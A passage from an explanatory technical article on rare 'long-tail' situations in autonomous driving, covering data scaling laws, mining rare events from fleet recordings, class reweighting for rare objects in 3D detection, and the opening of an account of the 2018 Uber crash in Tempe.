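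According to the same researchers' scaling law, quadrupling all 2 million demonstrations would cut average error by about 23%, which would take 6 million more demonstrations. The highway type improved by about as much with 1,926 more. This evidence covers only two types and measures path error instead of danger, but it suggests that choosing the right data can take thousands of times fewer demonstrations than collecting more of everything. *OpenLongTail* (2026), which makes synthetic training data from ordinary videos, similarly reports that extra data helps most when its source resembles the rare situations of interest.

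More data can also help with situations missing from the training set. Zheng and colleagues removed two types of situation from the training data, including passing obstacles at highway speed, and trained a model on the other 21. As the data grew from 50,000 to 2 million demonstrations, the model's error on the two missing types fell towards its error on similar types in the training set. The model had seen fast driving and slow passing separately and could combine them. It is unclear whether more data would also help with situations that have no familiar parts.

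### The dispute over scale

This ability to combine skills is the best argument for scale, because it means a fleet does not have to record every situation. Baniodeh and colleagues list more training data among the ways to improve performance in long-tail scenarios. They also found that 10 miles of observing other road users were as useful for training as 2 to 3 miles of human demonstrations, although Waymo's own cars had recorded both. Their claim that scale helps is weaker than the theory Koopman criticizes, that enough data will eventually capture every edge case.

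Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua agree that scaling is necessary but argue that it is far too slow. They assume that loss falls as the amount of data to the power −0.1. Reducing it from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, a factor of 10,000, would then take

(10⁴)^(1/0.1) = 10⁴⁰

times as much data. The sum is right, but the exponent is doubtful. In their companion post, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute an exponent below 0.1 to the "Chinchilla law", a formula for the loss of language models from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

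L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of model parameters, D is the amount of text, and E is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from another collection of text and got 0.353 for both exponents. The table repeats Mobileye's calculation with these values and with the two values measured for driving.

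| Exponent for data | Source | Data for a tenfold cut | Data for a 10,000-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Mobileye's assumption | 10¹⁰ times | 10⁴⁰ times |
| 0.188 | Zheng and colleagues, driving | 200,000 times | 2 × 10²¹ times |
| 0.28 | Chinchilla, text | 4,000 times | 2 × 10¹⁴ times |
| 0.353 | Chinchilla formula, other text | 700 times | 2 × 10¹¹ times |
| 0.396 | Naumann and colleagues, driving | 300 times | 10¹⁰ times |

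With Chinchilla's exponent, cutting the loss by a factor of 10,000 would take about 10¹⁴ times as much data instead of 10⁴⁰. This applies only to the part of the loss above 1.69, the floor in Chinchilla's formula. No amount of data could cut the total loss by that factor, because it can never fall below the floor.

Leaving out the floor may explain Mobileye's small exponent. With Chinchilla's published constants and an unlimited model size, growing the data from 100 billion to a trillion tokens lowers total loss from 2.03 to 1.87. A plain power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.04. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists a study with an exponent below 0.1, but that value (0.095) is for loss against model size, not Chinchilla's exponent for data.

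Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also derive 0.1 from theory. Their signal-to-noise argument gives an exponent of (s−1)/(2s) for a Zipf distribution, which is half the exponent at which the unseen share falls. They get 0.1 by choosing s = 1.25, but give no measurement of s for driving.

Mobileye's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Even with the most favourable exponent in the table, a 10,000-fold cut would take about 10¹⁴ hours of driving, starting from Naumann and colleagues' largest dataset. A million cars, each driving an hour a day, would take about 280,000 years to collect that much. Extrapolating any of these curves that far is also unreliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Chinchilla's formula, fitted to small training runs, predicted larger runs less accurately as the gap in computing power grew.

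The amount of data needed for a tenfold cut depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.396, it would take about 2.7 million hours of driving, roughly six times what Waymo's study used. No fleet could collect enough if the exponent were 0.1.

A bigger weakness in Mobileye's calculation is that it treats loss as a failure rate. Naumann and colleagues also measured how often the model's path ended more than two metres from the human driver's. This miss rate had almost the same exponent as the average error, but its floor was 35% instead of 54%, so it fell further with the same data. Dangerous failures could fall faster or slower than either measure. None of the three driving studies measured dangerous failures separately for rare situations, so their curves cannot settle the dispute.

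### A test for one scenario class

A developer can still measure the curve for a scenario class that matters. In a hypothetical example, engineers train the policy on 250, 500 and 1,000 separate encounters with stopped school buses and keep the rest of the training data the same. The fleet encounters one such bus every 100,000 miles, and the target is a failure rate of 1%.

Suppose the failure rate falls from 7.9% to 6.9% to 6.0% as the number of encounters in the training data doubles twice. Each doubling removes about 13% of failures, which gives a power-law exponent of about 0.2. Getting from 6% to 1% would then take 6⁵, or about 7,800, times as many encounters. The million-car fleet would have to drive 780 billion miles to collect them, which would take 65 years, so waiting for more fleet data will not work.

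If the rates are 24%, 12% and 6%, the exponent is 1 and the policy needs only 5,000 more encounters. The million-car fleet would collect them in about two weeks. The fleet that drives two million miles a week would need almost five years, so its engineers would have to find or make examples some other way.

The test set must be large enough to tell these curves apart. With 1,000 test encounters, the standard error on a 6% failure rate is about 0.8 percentage points. That is small enough to tell the steep curve from the flat one, but it leaves the flat curve's exponent very uncertain.

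## Finding rare events in fleet logs

An engineer who cannot wait for new driving to supply enough examples can search the driving that the fleet already records. Mining means searching recorded driving for rare or difficult examples to label and train on. It usually runs as a loop:

1. Choose a signal that is more common in the wanted events than in ordinary driving, such as hard braking.
2. Run it on the cars as they drive, or on an archive of stored recordings.
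3. Review the clips it returns and discard the false alarms.
4. Label the objects, events or correct actions in the remaining clips.
5. Retrain the model on most of the new examples and keep the rest as tests.
6. Search again with the retrained model, which will probably fail in different places.

A signal that runs on the cars can check far more driving than a company could store. But the cars upload only what the signal selects, so if engineers think of a better signal a month later, they have to wait for the events to happen again. They can search an archive as often as they like, but it contains only the driving the company kept.

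### False alarms outnumber the finds

Suppose an archive holds 10 million clips of 30 seconds each, and one clip in 100,000 shows a ladder lying in the lane. That makes 100 relevant clips. An invented ladder detector has 90% recall, meaning that it returns 90% of the relevant clips, and it also returns 0.1% of the irrelevant ones:

- relevant clips returned: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- irrelevant clips returned: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

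Fewer than one in 100 of the returned clips shows a ladder. At 30 seconds per clip, reviewing them all takes 84 hours, or nearly an hour for each ladder found. Perfect recall would find only ten more ladders, while halving the false alarm rate would save about 42 hours of review.

A slower, more accurate filter could check the 10,090 returned clips before people do. If it kept 90% of the ladders and 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would get 81 ladders and 100 false alarms. This assumes that the two filters make unrelated mistakes. If both misclassify the same kind of road marking as ladders, the second filter removes far fewer false alarms.

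Recall is harder to measure than the false alarm rate, because the ten missed ladders are among almost 10 million unreturned clips. A random sample of 100,000 of those clips would contain 0.1 missed ladders on average. A more practical test is to collect ladder clips from another source, such as crash reports, and count how many the search returns.

### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Finds | Typical false alarms | Misses |
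|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking or driver takeover | Events that forced a reaction | Late braking in ordinary traffic, takeovers for convenience | Hazards that nobody reacted to |
| Model disagrees with driver | Situations the policy would have handled differently | Two equally good choices | Situations that both get wrong |
| Models disagree with each other | Objects unlike the training data | Distant or half-hidden objects | Mistakes the models share |
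| Slower offline model | Objects the car's model missed or recognised late | The offline model's own errors | Objects that both models miss |
| Text or image search | More examples of a known situation | Scenes that merely look similar | Anything nobody searches for |
| Scoring by a vision-language model | Many kinds of unusual scene | Odd scenes that don't affect driving | Brief events and events off camera |

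Hard braking is the easiest signal to compute, since a car can measure it without processing images. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard prepared for European approval, counts automatic emergency braking and other harsh manoeuvres as indirect measures of safety. Tesla reports that emergency braking was 74–84% less frequent with its supervised driving system than in manual driving with active safety features, but the comparison does not control for traffic or weather. If the difference is real, searching for hard braking will return fewer clips as the system improves, even if serious failures remain.

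Disagreement between the policy and the driver can reveal a problem before anyone has to brake, but the driver's choice is not the only correct one. In the earlier freeway example, a safe lane change made two seconds early differed from the human path by 1.3 metres on average, so a trigger set at one metre would flag it as a failure.

An offline model has more computing time and can use later frames. If a dark shape becomes recognisable as a ladder when the car is 20 metres away, the model can follow it back through the recording and label it at 80 metres. Engineers can then compare those labels with what the car's own model detected at the time.

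### Tesla's triggers and shadow mode

In 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described a mining loop for object detection. According to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), Tesla ran new networks in "shadow mode" on customers' cars, where they made predictions without controlling the car. The company compared these predictions with the old network's predictions, the radar readings and the driver's behaviour.

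Tesla used more than 200 triggers to select clips for collection. Some detected contradictions, for example between two cameras or between a camera and the radar. Others detected situations that engineers expected to be difficult, such as entering a tunnel or following a car with objects on its roof. Developing the triggers took four months. Tesla then labelled the clips using offline networks, radar data and human reviewers, and retrained the network. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, engineers also turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions. After seven rounds of collection, labelling and retraining, the dataset held a million 10-second videos, or about 2,800 hours.

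An audience member asked Karpathy whether Tesla could automate writing triggers. He thought it would be very hard, because a general trigger would not represent the specific ways the network fails. A person has to realise that tunnels might be a problem before anyone can write a tunnel trigger.

Tesla has since moved to an end-to-end model, but its later accounts describe similar methods. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (Elluswamy, 2025) lists explicit triggers, small networks that detect particular scenarios, and comparisons between what the model predicted and what happened. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (February 2026), Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, added that the company decides what is interesting, such as school buses and crossing fire engines, before it collects any data. His latest account, a June 2026 talk with the same title, mentions a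 growing database of long-tail situations but doesn't detail how Tesla finds them.

Elluswamy says the fleet can produce 500 years of driving a day. At that rate, it would fill the 10-million-clip archive in about 27 minutes. A trigger with a 0.1% false alarm rate would select more than 500,000 irrelevant clips a day, so Tesla would need much more precise triggers or a limit on uploads. The talks do not give false alarm rates or measure how much the mined data improved driving. The talks are Tesla's own account, and TechTalks reported the company's claims without testing them.

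### Separating rare objects from hard ones

A detector can be unsure about an object because it has trained on few similar ones, or because the sensors captured too little of it. More training examples should help with an oddly shaped trailer, but they help little with a distant car that returns three laser points. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo (2022) call objects like the trailer rare and objects like the distant car hard, and they develop two methods for finding rare vehicles.

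One method measures disagreement among five detectors trained identically except for their random starting values. For each object, it calculates the variance of the five detection scores, counting a missed detection as zero. It then keeps only objects that have more than 200 laser points and are less than 50 metres away, which removes most of the hard ones.

The other method estimates how unusual an object is. The detector represents each object as a list of numbers called features, and similar objects have similar features. A normalizing flow, a type of network that learns a probability distribution, estimates the probability density p(x) of an object's features x. The rareness score is

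r = −log p(x)

so an object with few similar neighbours gets a high score.

To compare the methods, Jiang and colleagues started with a detector trained on a labelled tenth of the training data in Waymo's public dataset. Each method then chose 1,268 more vehicles for people to label, about 3% of those remaining. They treated vehicles larger than 7 metres as a known rare group and counted how many each method chose.

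| Method of choosing | Share of large vehicles |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, hard objects removed | 24.6% |
| Density | 30.6% |
| Density, hard objects removed | 31.9% |

Filtering out hard objects, based only on laser-point count and distance, nearly doubled the share of large vehicles found by disagreement. The same filter made little difference to the density method because that method already found so many large vehicles.

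Labelling the chosen vehicles also improved the detector. Its average precision on large vehicles (an accuracy score out of 100) was 35.5 when the vehicles to label were chosen at random and 48.3 when they were chosen by the density method. Choosing the vehicles that the detector handled worst gave 34.1, no better than random, even though this method had access to the correct labels. The worst errors were mostly on hard objects, and more labels could not fix those errors.

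The paper's headline gain is larger, but its cause is less clear. An offline model labelled the vehicles that people had not, and the best combined method raised the score on large vehicles by 31%, from 43.6 to 57.1. The detector that scored 43.6 had received no additional human labels, so part of the gain may come from having more of them. Offline labelling also worked less well on large vehicles than on ordinary ones. Automatic labels were about as good as human labels for ordinary vehicles, but on large vehicles the detector without additional human labels scored well below the 60.2 of a detector trained entirely on human labels. The mining method matched that 60.2 when people labelled 6% of the remaining vehicles instead of 3%.

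These are Waymo's own results, although other researchers can repeat the experiment on the public data. Large vehicles make up a few per cent of all vehicles, so they are far more common than most long-tail events. The filter that removes hard objects could also remove dangerous ones, since a piece of tyre may never return 200 laser points. The 50-metre limit matters less, because people label a chosen vehicle throughout the clip, including frames where it is further away.

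### Scoring scenes with a vision-language model

Scoring individual objects can miss an ordinary car in an unusual situation, such as driving the wrong way. Huang and colleagues used a vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to score whole scenes for the nuReasoning dataset. They gave it 30-second clips from the front camera at one frame per second and prompted it to describe the scene, summarise the ego vehicle's behaviour, list anything unusual and state whether this had changed that behaviour. The model then assessed how dangerous and how rare the situation was, assigned one or more of 14 scenario types and gave a score from 1 to 10.

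| Score | Meaning | Share of final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal driving | None |
| 3–4 | Something unusual that doesn't affect the ego vehicle | None |
| 5–6 | The ego vehicle has to slow, yield or otherwise adjust | 81.3% |
| 7–8 | Elevated risk, such as strong braking or an evasive lane change | 18.3% |
| 9–10 | Extremely rare, with a collision imminent or a highly unusual hazard | 0.4% |

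Only clips that scored 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them. The experts then marked when the ego vehicle had to make a decision, and each final clip covers the 10 seconds before and after that moment. The finished dataset has 20,000 clips, about 80 of which scored 9 or 10. Kannan (2026) says in Motional's own account, *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, that the clips came from 10,000 hours of human driving.

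Motional's search was much easier than the one in the ladder example, so their confirmation rates of 82% and 0.9% are not directly comparable. Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs, and normal driving made up only 44.3% of the scenario types in the remaining pool of more than 100,000 clips. If the experts confirmed only the 20,000 final clips, they rejected about 4,500, which implies a false alarm rate of very roughly 6% among the irrelevant clips. At that rate, a search of the 10-million-clip archive would return about 600,000 irrelevant clips, although ordinary driving may be easier to reject than the clips in Motional's pool.

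Because the score depends on how the ego vehicle reacted, hazards that the driver failed to notice get lower scores. Under the prompt, a clip of a driver passing dangerously close to a cyclist without slowing or steering away should score lower than one in which the driver brakes. Sampling one frame per second from one camera can also miss brief events and anything approaching from the side. Nobody reviewed the clips that scored below 5, so the share of relevant clips the process missed is unknown.

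Huang and colleagues also tested how well planners transfer between the mined clips and NAVSIM, a benchmark that does not focus on the long tail. On the nuReasoning test, a planner trained on NAVSIM scored 52.6, against 65.0 for one trained on the mined clips. On NAVSIM's test, a planner trained on the mined clips with extra reasoning labels scored 72.7, against 82.0 for the planner trained on NAVSIM. Different sensors and scoring methods may explain part of both gaps. Even so, adding mined clips to ordinary driving data is safer than replacing that data with them.

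Some of these results come from Motional itself. Outsiders can check the released clips, but they can't measure recall because the release leaves out the rejected clips.

### Mobileye's Meteor

The nuReasoning search looks for unusual scenes whether or not a driving model fails in them. Meteor, Mobileye's mining agent, starts from the failures of the model being trained. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua base it on boosting, a family of methods that repeatedly give more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. They describe classical boosting as minimising the largest loss on any single example. A mislabelled example can ruin this, because its loss stays high when the model gives the right answer.

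They propose "scenario boosting" instead, which minimises the average loss within the worst scenario class:

min over θ of max over s ∈ S of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼G(s) [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

Here f_θ is the model, S is the set of scenario classes, and G(s) supplies variations of class s, each with an input x and a correct output y. E is the average over those variations. In a hypothetical example, a mislabelled frame has a loss of 10, similar frames with correct labels have an average loss of 0.2, and partly hidden pedestrians have an average loss of 2. Classical boosting would concentrate on the mislabelled frame, while scenario boosting would select the pedestrians because their average loss is higher.

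Meteor searches for the worst class in six steps:

1. A vision-language model indexes millions of hours of driving. It gives each clip a description of about 120 words, scores for properties such as visibility and rarity, and categories such as weather and road type. The index also stores embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar items close together, for clips, frames and individual objects.
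2. The agent examines a failure on the training set and proposes a cause. In one example, it suggests that the model gives pedestrians too low a score when their head or legs are hidden.
3. It writes several search queries for the proposed class, such as "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood".
4. It runs the queries, ranks the results again and selects the most informative clips.
5. It tests the driving model on them. If the loss is significantly worse than average, it accepts the proposed cause.
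6. It passes the clips to the training process, with generated variations if there are too few real ones.

In another example, from Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), the model overlooks low, faint obstacles that blend into the road. The company contrasts such repeatable failures with "black swans", combinations of conditions so unlikely that training on them is unrealistic.

The test in step 5 helps protect against single bad labels, but it could still accept false explanations. If the agent proposed 1,000 false causes and the test had a 5% false-positive rate, about 50 would pass by chance. Selecting "informative" clips before the test could make this worse if the selection favours high-loss clips. Engineers could avoid both problems by retesting each accepted cause on clips that played no part in the selection.

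The objective also does not account for how often a class occurs or how much harm it causes, unless the loss includes them. Nor does it distinguish rare classes from hard ones. Pedestrians in dense fog might always have the highest average loss because the cameras cannot show them, and training would keep concentrating on that class without improving it. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest removing such cases first.

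Both accounts come from Mobileye. They describe the method and show examples, but don't report any measured gain in driving performance or how many proposed causes failed the test.

### What every search can miss

Some events don't show up in any signal. Suppose a child steps off the kerb behind a parked van, and the car passes safely without the driver noticing. The driver doesn't brake, and a model that also failed to detect the child would have driven the same path, so neither braking nor disagreement between the driver and the model would flag the clip.

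Engineers can estimate how many events a search missed by comparing two signals. If signal A finds 60 events, signal B finds 45 and they share 30, then A found 30 of B's 45, or two-thirds. If A finds the same share of all events, the total is

60 × 45 / 30 = 90

Together the signals found 75 of an estimated 90 events, so about 15 are missing. The estimate works only if the signals are independent. If there were another 100 events that neither signal could detect, the counts would be the same and the estimate would still be 90. Signals that fail for different reasons, such as braking and an offline model that uses later frames, give a better estimate than two similar networks.

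Label errors are a problem because they look like rare examples. When Jiang and colleagues examined the vehicles with the highest rareness scores, they found incorrectly drawn boxes among the large trucks and trailers. If one object in 10,000 had a wrong label and one in 100,000 was a truly rare vehicle, a search that ranked both groups equally high would return ten errors for every rare vehicle. People should check the labels of the examples a search returns before giving those examples extra weight in training, or the model will learn the errors more strongly.

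Text searches and hand-written triggers can find only what someone has thought to describe. Meteor gives the task of describing to a vision-language model, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua still define a repeatable error as a scenario that the agent can name. Jiang and colleagues showed that searching for one known property can worsen overall performance. When they chose the vehicles that the detector predicted to be largest, its score on large vehicles rose to 49.8, slightly above the density method's 48.3. But its score on all vehicles was 86.5, below the 87.3 from random choice and the 88.2 from the density method.

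Engineers can use a density score to look for unfamiliar types of event without naming them in advance, then use text or image search to collect more of each. The score still depends on the detector's features, so a fallen rider will not look rare if the detector represents the rider in the same way as a shadow. Reviewing a small random sample of clips is the only part of the search that does not depend on a model detecting something or a driver noticing it. The sample will rarely contain a one-in-100,000 event, but it can reveal more common types that none of the signals flagged.

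## Reweighting perception training for rare objects

Mining adds rare objects to a training set, but common objects usually still outnumber them by hundreds to one. When engineers train a detector, the perception network that locates and classifies objects, they can compensate by giving each rare object more weight in the loss or by showing it to the network more often.

### How uneven the labels are

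*nuScenes* (2019) introduced a driving dataset of the same name, in which people marked objects from 23 classes with 3D boxes. The car count below comes from Scale AI, which labelled the data, and the other counts come from *data card nuScenes*, which reproduces the dataset's statistics. The last two columns give the weight of one box relative to one car box under two schemes explained below.

| Class | Labelled boxes | Inverse-frequency weight | Effective-number weight (β = 0.9999) |
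|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 1 | 1 |
| Adult | 208,240 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Debris | 3,016 | 164 | 3.8 |
| Child | 2,066 | 239 | 5.4 |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 460 | 9.8 |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 981 | 20 |

These counts overstate the variety, because the same object gets a new box every half second. If each stroller stayed in view for ten seconds, 1,072 boxes would show only about 54 strollers.

The official nuScenes benchmark leaves out most of these classes. It merges or removes classes with fewer than 10,000 bounding boxes, so only ten remain. It groups children with other pedestrians and excludes strollers, wheelchairs and debris, so missing a stroller doesn't lower a detector's score.

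Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this in *Argoverse 2* by choosing crowded scenes with under-represented objects. Their dataset has 30 classes, 26 of which have at least 6,000 boxes. But it has ten labelled frames a second and nuScenes has two, so 6,000 boxes cover about as much time as 1,200 boxes in nuScenes, which is close to the number of stroller boxes there. Their baseline detector did poorly on strollers, wheelchairs and dogs.

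*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (Peri, Dave and colleagues, 2022) reports a ratio between the most and least common classes of 1,670 in nuScenes and 2,500 in Argoverse 2. The Argoverse 2 ratio is inconsistent with the 6,000-box minimum, because together they imply 15 million boxes in the most common class. At Wilson and colleagues' average of 75 boxes a frame, the whole dataset has only about 11 million.

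### Changing how much each object counts

The simplest remedy multiplies the loss on each object by a weight for its class. Inverse-frequency weighting uses

w_c = N / (C·n_c)

where N is the total number of boxes, C is the number of classes and n_c is the number of boxes in class c. Every class then has the same total weight, so one stroller box counts as much as 493,322 / 1,072 = 460 car boxes. The side effect is instability. One wrong stroller label does as much damage as 460 wrong car labels, and a training batch that happens to contain a stroller produces a much larger update than one that does not.

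Effective-number weighting assumes that new examples become less informative as a class grows. Suppose that a class has M possible appearances and that the first n − 1 examples cover E₍ₙ₋₁₎ of them. The next example repeats one of these with probability E₍ₙ₋₁₎/M and otherwise adds a new one. On average, therefore, Eₙ = 1 + βE₍ₙ₋₁₎, where β = 1 − 1/M. Solving this gives the effective number of examples, and the weight is its inverse:

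Eₙ = (1 − βⁿ) / (1 − β), w_c ∝ 1 / E₍ₙ_c₎

With β = 0.9999, M is 10,000:

- cars: (1 − 0.9999^493,322) / 0.0001 ≈ 10,000
- strollers: (1 − 0.9999^1,072) / 0.0001 ≈ 1,017

A stroller box therefore gets 9.8 times the weight of a car box, instead of 460 times. Almost all of the difference comes from the cars, because the method treats 493,322 car boxes as 10,000 distinct examples but counts nearly all the stroller boxes as distinct.

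The ratio depends heavily on β, which engineers have to guess. It would be 1.5 with β = 0.999 and 93 with β = 0.99999. The method also usually applies one β to every class, although objects vary far more within some classes than within others. *SemLT3D* (2026), a paper on detecting rare objects with cameras alone, notes for example that debris can mean trash containers, ladders or fallen cargo.

Focal loss ignores class counts and gives more weight to examples that the network currently gets wrong:

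FL = −(1 − p)^γ log p

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, and γ is often 2. Under ordinary log loss, an example with p = 0.1 has about 45 times the loss of one with p = 0.95. Focal loss with γ = 2 raises that ratio to about 14,500. This stops the many easy background locations from dominating training, but it also concentrates training on wrong labels and on distant objects that the sensors barely captured. Focal loss also doesn't solve class imbalance by itself. The standard lidar detector that Peri and colleagues retrained already used it and scored 0.1 out of 100 on strollers.

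Logit adjustment changes the scores, or logits, that a network produces before converting them into probabilities. If f_c is the score for class c and π_c is the class's share of the training data, engineers can add τ log π_c to each score during training, with τ usually set to 1. The network then has to give a rare class a higher raw score to overcome this handicap. They can instead leave training alone and choose the class with the highest

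f_c − τ log π_c

afterwards. If a network gives odds of 1 to 100 that a shape is a stroller and not a car, this correction multiplies them by 460, giving 4.6 to 1, and the software chooses the stroller. Correcting afterwards needs no retraining and keeps the original scores. The adjusted scores, however, describe an imaginary road where strollers are as common as cars.

### Showing rare objects more often

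Engineers can also leave the loss alone and change what the network trains on. Repeat sampling shows frames that contain class c more often, by a factor of

r_c = max(1, √(t / f_c))

where f_c is the share of frames that contain the class and t is a threshold. If t were 1% and strollers appeared in 0.04% of frames, the network would train on those frames five times as often. A frame with several classes gets the largest of their factors. The side effect is that everything else in the frame repeats too. Someone is usually pushing the stroller, so repeating strollers also repeats adults.

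Class-balanced grouping and sampling goes further and aims to give every class an equal share of appearances:

r_c = (1/C) / (m_c / Σⱼ mⱼ)

where m_c is the number of frames that contain class c. With ten classes, a class that makes up 0.1% of appearances gets a factor of 100. The method also groups classes of similar shape and size, such as pedestrians and traffic cones, and gives each group its own output layers. This is meant to keep common classes from dominating the others, but it depends on engineers choosing good groups.

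Pasting copies a rare object from one scene into another. If engineers want at least K strollers in each training scene and a scene has k, the software adds max(0, K − k) from a library, placing each one's laser points where they don't overlap another object. Pasting puts recorded strollers in new surroundings without repeating whole frames, but the strollers themselves stay the same, and some end up in implausible places. In *VERIA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise existing pasting methods for limited fine detail and poor placement.

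### What works for rare classes

Peri and colleagues tested several remedies on 18 nuScenes classes, which they sorted into common (more than 50,000 boxes), medium (5,000 to 50,000) and rare (fewer than 5,000). Their main detector, CenterPoint, uses only lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The scores below are average precision, out of 100.

| Version of CenterPoint | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
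|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared set of output layers | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 | 39.2 |
| Coarse labels added | 77.1 | 45.1 | 4.3 | 40.4 |
| Coarse labels, rebalancing stopped early | 73.8 | 44.5 | 7.4 | 40.3 |
| Coarse labels, camera filter | 77.1 | 49.0 | 9.4 | 43.6 |

The version with hand-chosen groups averaged 31.2 over all classes. Giving all 18 classes one shared set of layers raised this to 39.2. Adding coarse labels, so that a stroller also counted as a pedestrian and as an object, let the network apply what it learned from common classes to rare ones, but raised the score on rare classes by only 0.8 points.

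A common way to reduce false alarms is to stop rebalancing for the last five of 20 passes through the data, so that the network finishes training on realistic frequencies. This improved CenterPoint's scores on rare classes but lowered its scores on common ones by 3.3 points. It lowered the scores of two other detectors, PointPillars and TransFusion, on rare classes as well.

The camera filter, which keeps a lidar detection only if a separate camera-based detector found something nearby, helped most. The stroller score rose from 0.1 with hand-chosen groups to 4.3 with shared layers, 8.7 with coarse labels and 31.6 with the filter. The filter adds information about each object without changing any weights. Laser points often contain too little detail to distinguish a stroller from other small objects, and changing class weights can't add it. But the filter can only delete detections, so at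 night it could remove a real pedestrian whom the camera missed.

Rarity does not explain all of the differences between classes. The data contain almost twice as many boxes for children as for strollers, but the best version of CenterPoint scored only 5.3 on children. When Peri and colleagues stopped penalising it for labelling other kinds of pedestrian as children, the score rose to 15.2. For avoiding a collision, confusing a child with an adult is much less serious than failing to detect either, although a planner may want to leave more room for a child.

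On Argoverse 2, Peri and colleagues' version of CenterPoint scored 30.2 on rare classes, compared with 14.1 for the baseline from Wilson and colleagues. Peri and colleagues attribute the gain to class-balanced sampling and combining several lidar scans, but they do not separate the two effects. Adding coarse labels and the camera filter raised the rare-class score to 35.3, while the common-class score stayed at 79.0.

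More recent methods mostly try to add new information. In *FOMO-3D*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) combine lidar with two pretrained vision models, one for recognising objects and one for estimating depth, and report large gains on long-tailed 3D detection. *SemLT3D* trains a camera-only detector to match its features for each object to those of a vision-language model, which has learned from many more images. Lee and colleagues generate new rare objects as matching camera images and lidar points, then discard those that fail checks on appearance and geometry. They report better rare-class detection on nuScenes and on a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. The three methods use different sensors, so they cannot be ranked simply by their scores.

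### The costs of extra weight

Extra weight distorts the probabilities a detector reports. If the training loss weights strollers w times as heavily as the alternative, a network that fully learns it multiplies the odds it reports for a stroller by w. If a shape has a 1% chance of being a stroller and w is 460, the network reports 82%. A car that brakes whenever the reported probability exceeds 50% will brake for every such shape, needlessly in 99 of every 100 cases.

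Braking at 1% may still be right, as the earlier example of a fallen rider showed. But a planner that takes the 82% at face value and then multiplies it by the harm of hitting a stroller counts the correction twice. Engineers can recover the true probability p from the reported probability q:

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

This correction is only as accurate as the network's fit to the weighted loss, so developers should check the result on recordings where objects appear at their natural frequencies. Sampling and pasting need a similar correction, but their effective w is harder to calculate. Peri and colleagues found that rare classes tended to have lower confidence scores than common ones. Detections of common objects could therefore suppress those of rare objects when the software kept only the highest-scoring of overlapping detections from different classes.

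A network can also memorise the few examples it has. Repeating stroller frames 100 times in each of 20 passes would show it the same 54 or so strollers 2,000 times. Once it fits them perfectly, their loss is near zero and a weight of 460 makes little difference. Peri and colleagues found that giving each class several layers of its own led to overfitting, so they gave each class only one. Engineers can detect memorisation by testing on strollers that never appear in training. They need to assign each whole recording to either training or testing, because different frames of a recording can show the same stroller.

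Weights based on frequency also ignore harm. The nuScenes dataset has 727 boxes of police officers and 286 times as many of ordinary adults, so inverse-frequency weighting gives an officer 286 times the weight of an ordinary adult, although hitting either would be equally bad. Recognising the officer still matters because the officer may be directing traffic. A plastic bag and a fallen ladder get the same weight because both are classed as debris. Frequencies also change with location. Wilson and colleagues report that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as common in Miami as in Detroit.

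When the training data match the road, the weight that removes the implicit discount defined earlier is

w_k ∝ h_k / ℓ_k

the average harm in situation k divided by its average loss.

### Obstacles without a label

Class weights do not help a detector find an object that nobody labelled, such as a mattress in the road, because the detector learns to treat it as background.

One alternative is to train a detector to recognise a single broad class of obstacle. Peri and colleagues train theirs to recognise "object" as well as the specific classes, but they discard the "object" detections during testing. An engineer could keep those detections for collision avoidance. The detector would still have learned only from labelled objects, so it might not recognise something missing from the labels, such as a mattress.

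Occupancy detection divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each contains something solid, without using object classes. Engineers can make the training labels by combining laser scans from a whole clip, removing the road surface and marking the cells that still contain laser points as occupied. The planner avoids occupied cells, whether they contain a mattress or a car.

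The method can miss obstacles or react to harmless things. If the software treats everything within 10 centimetres of the road surface as ground, it will miss a ladder 8 centimetres high. Steam or a drifting plastic bag can fill cells and make the car brake. Occupancy alone can't predict movement, so engineers add an estimate of each cell's speed. If the network predicts occupancy from camera images, an unusual shape still contributes little to the average loss.

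Training without class labels makes far more data usable. Wilson and colleagues trained a network to predict the next second of laser measurements from the previous second, a task that requires no human labels. Increasing the training set from 125 to 16,000 recordings cut the average distance error by 45%. They did not test whether this helped the network find unfamiliar obstacles.

### The Tempe crash

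A car can detect an object, fail to classify it reliably, and handle it badly. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was dark, and the car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour with a human operator at the wheel. The table is based on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

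| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
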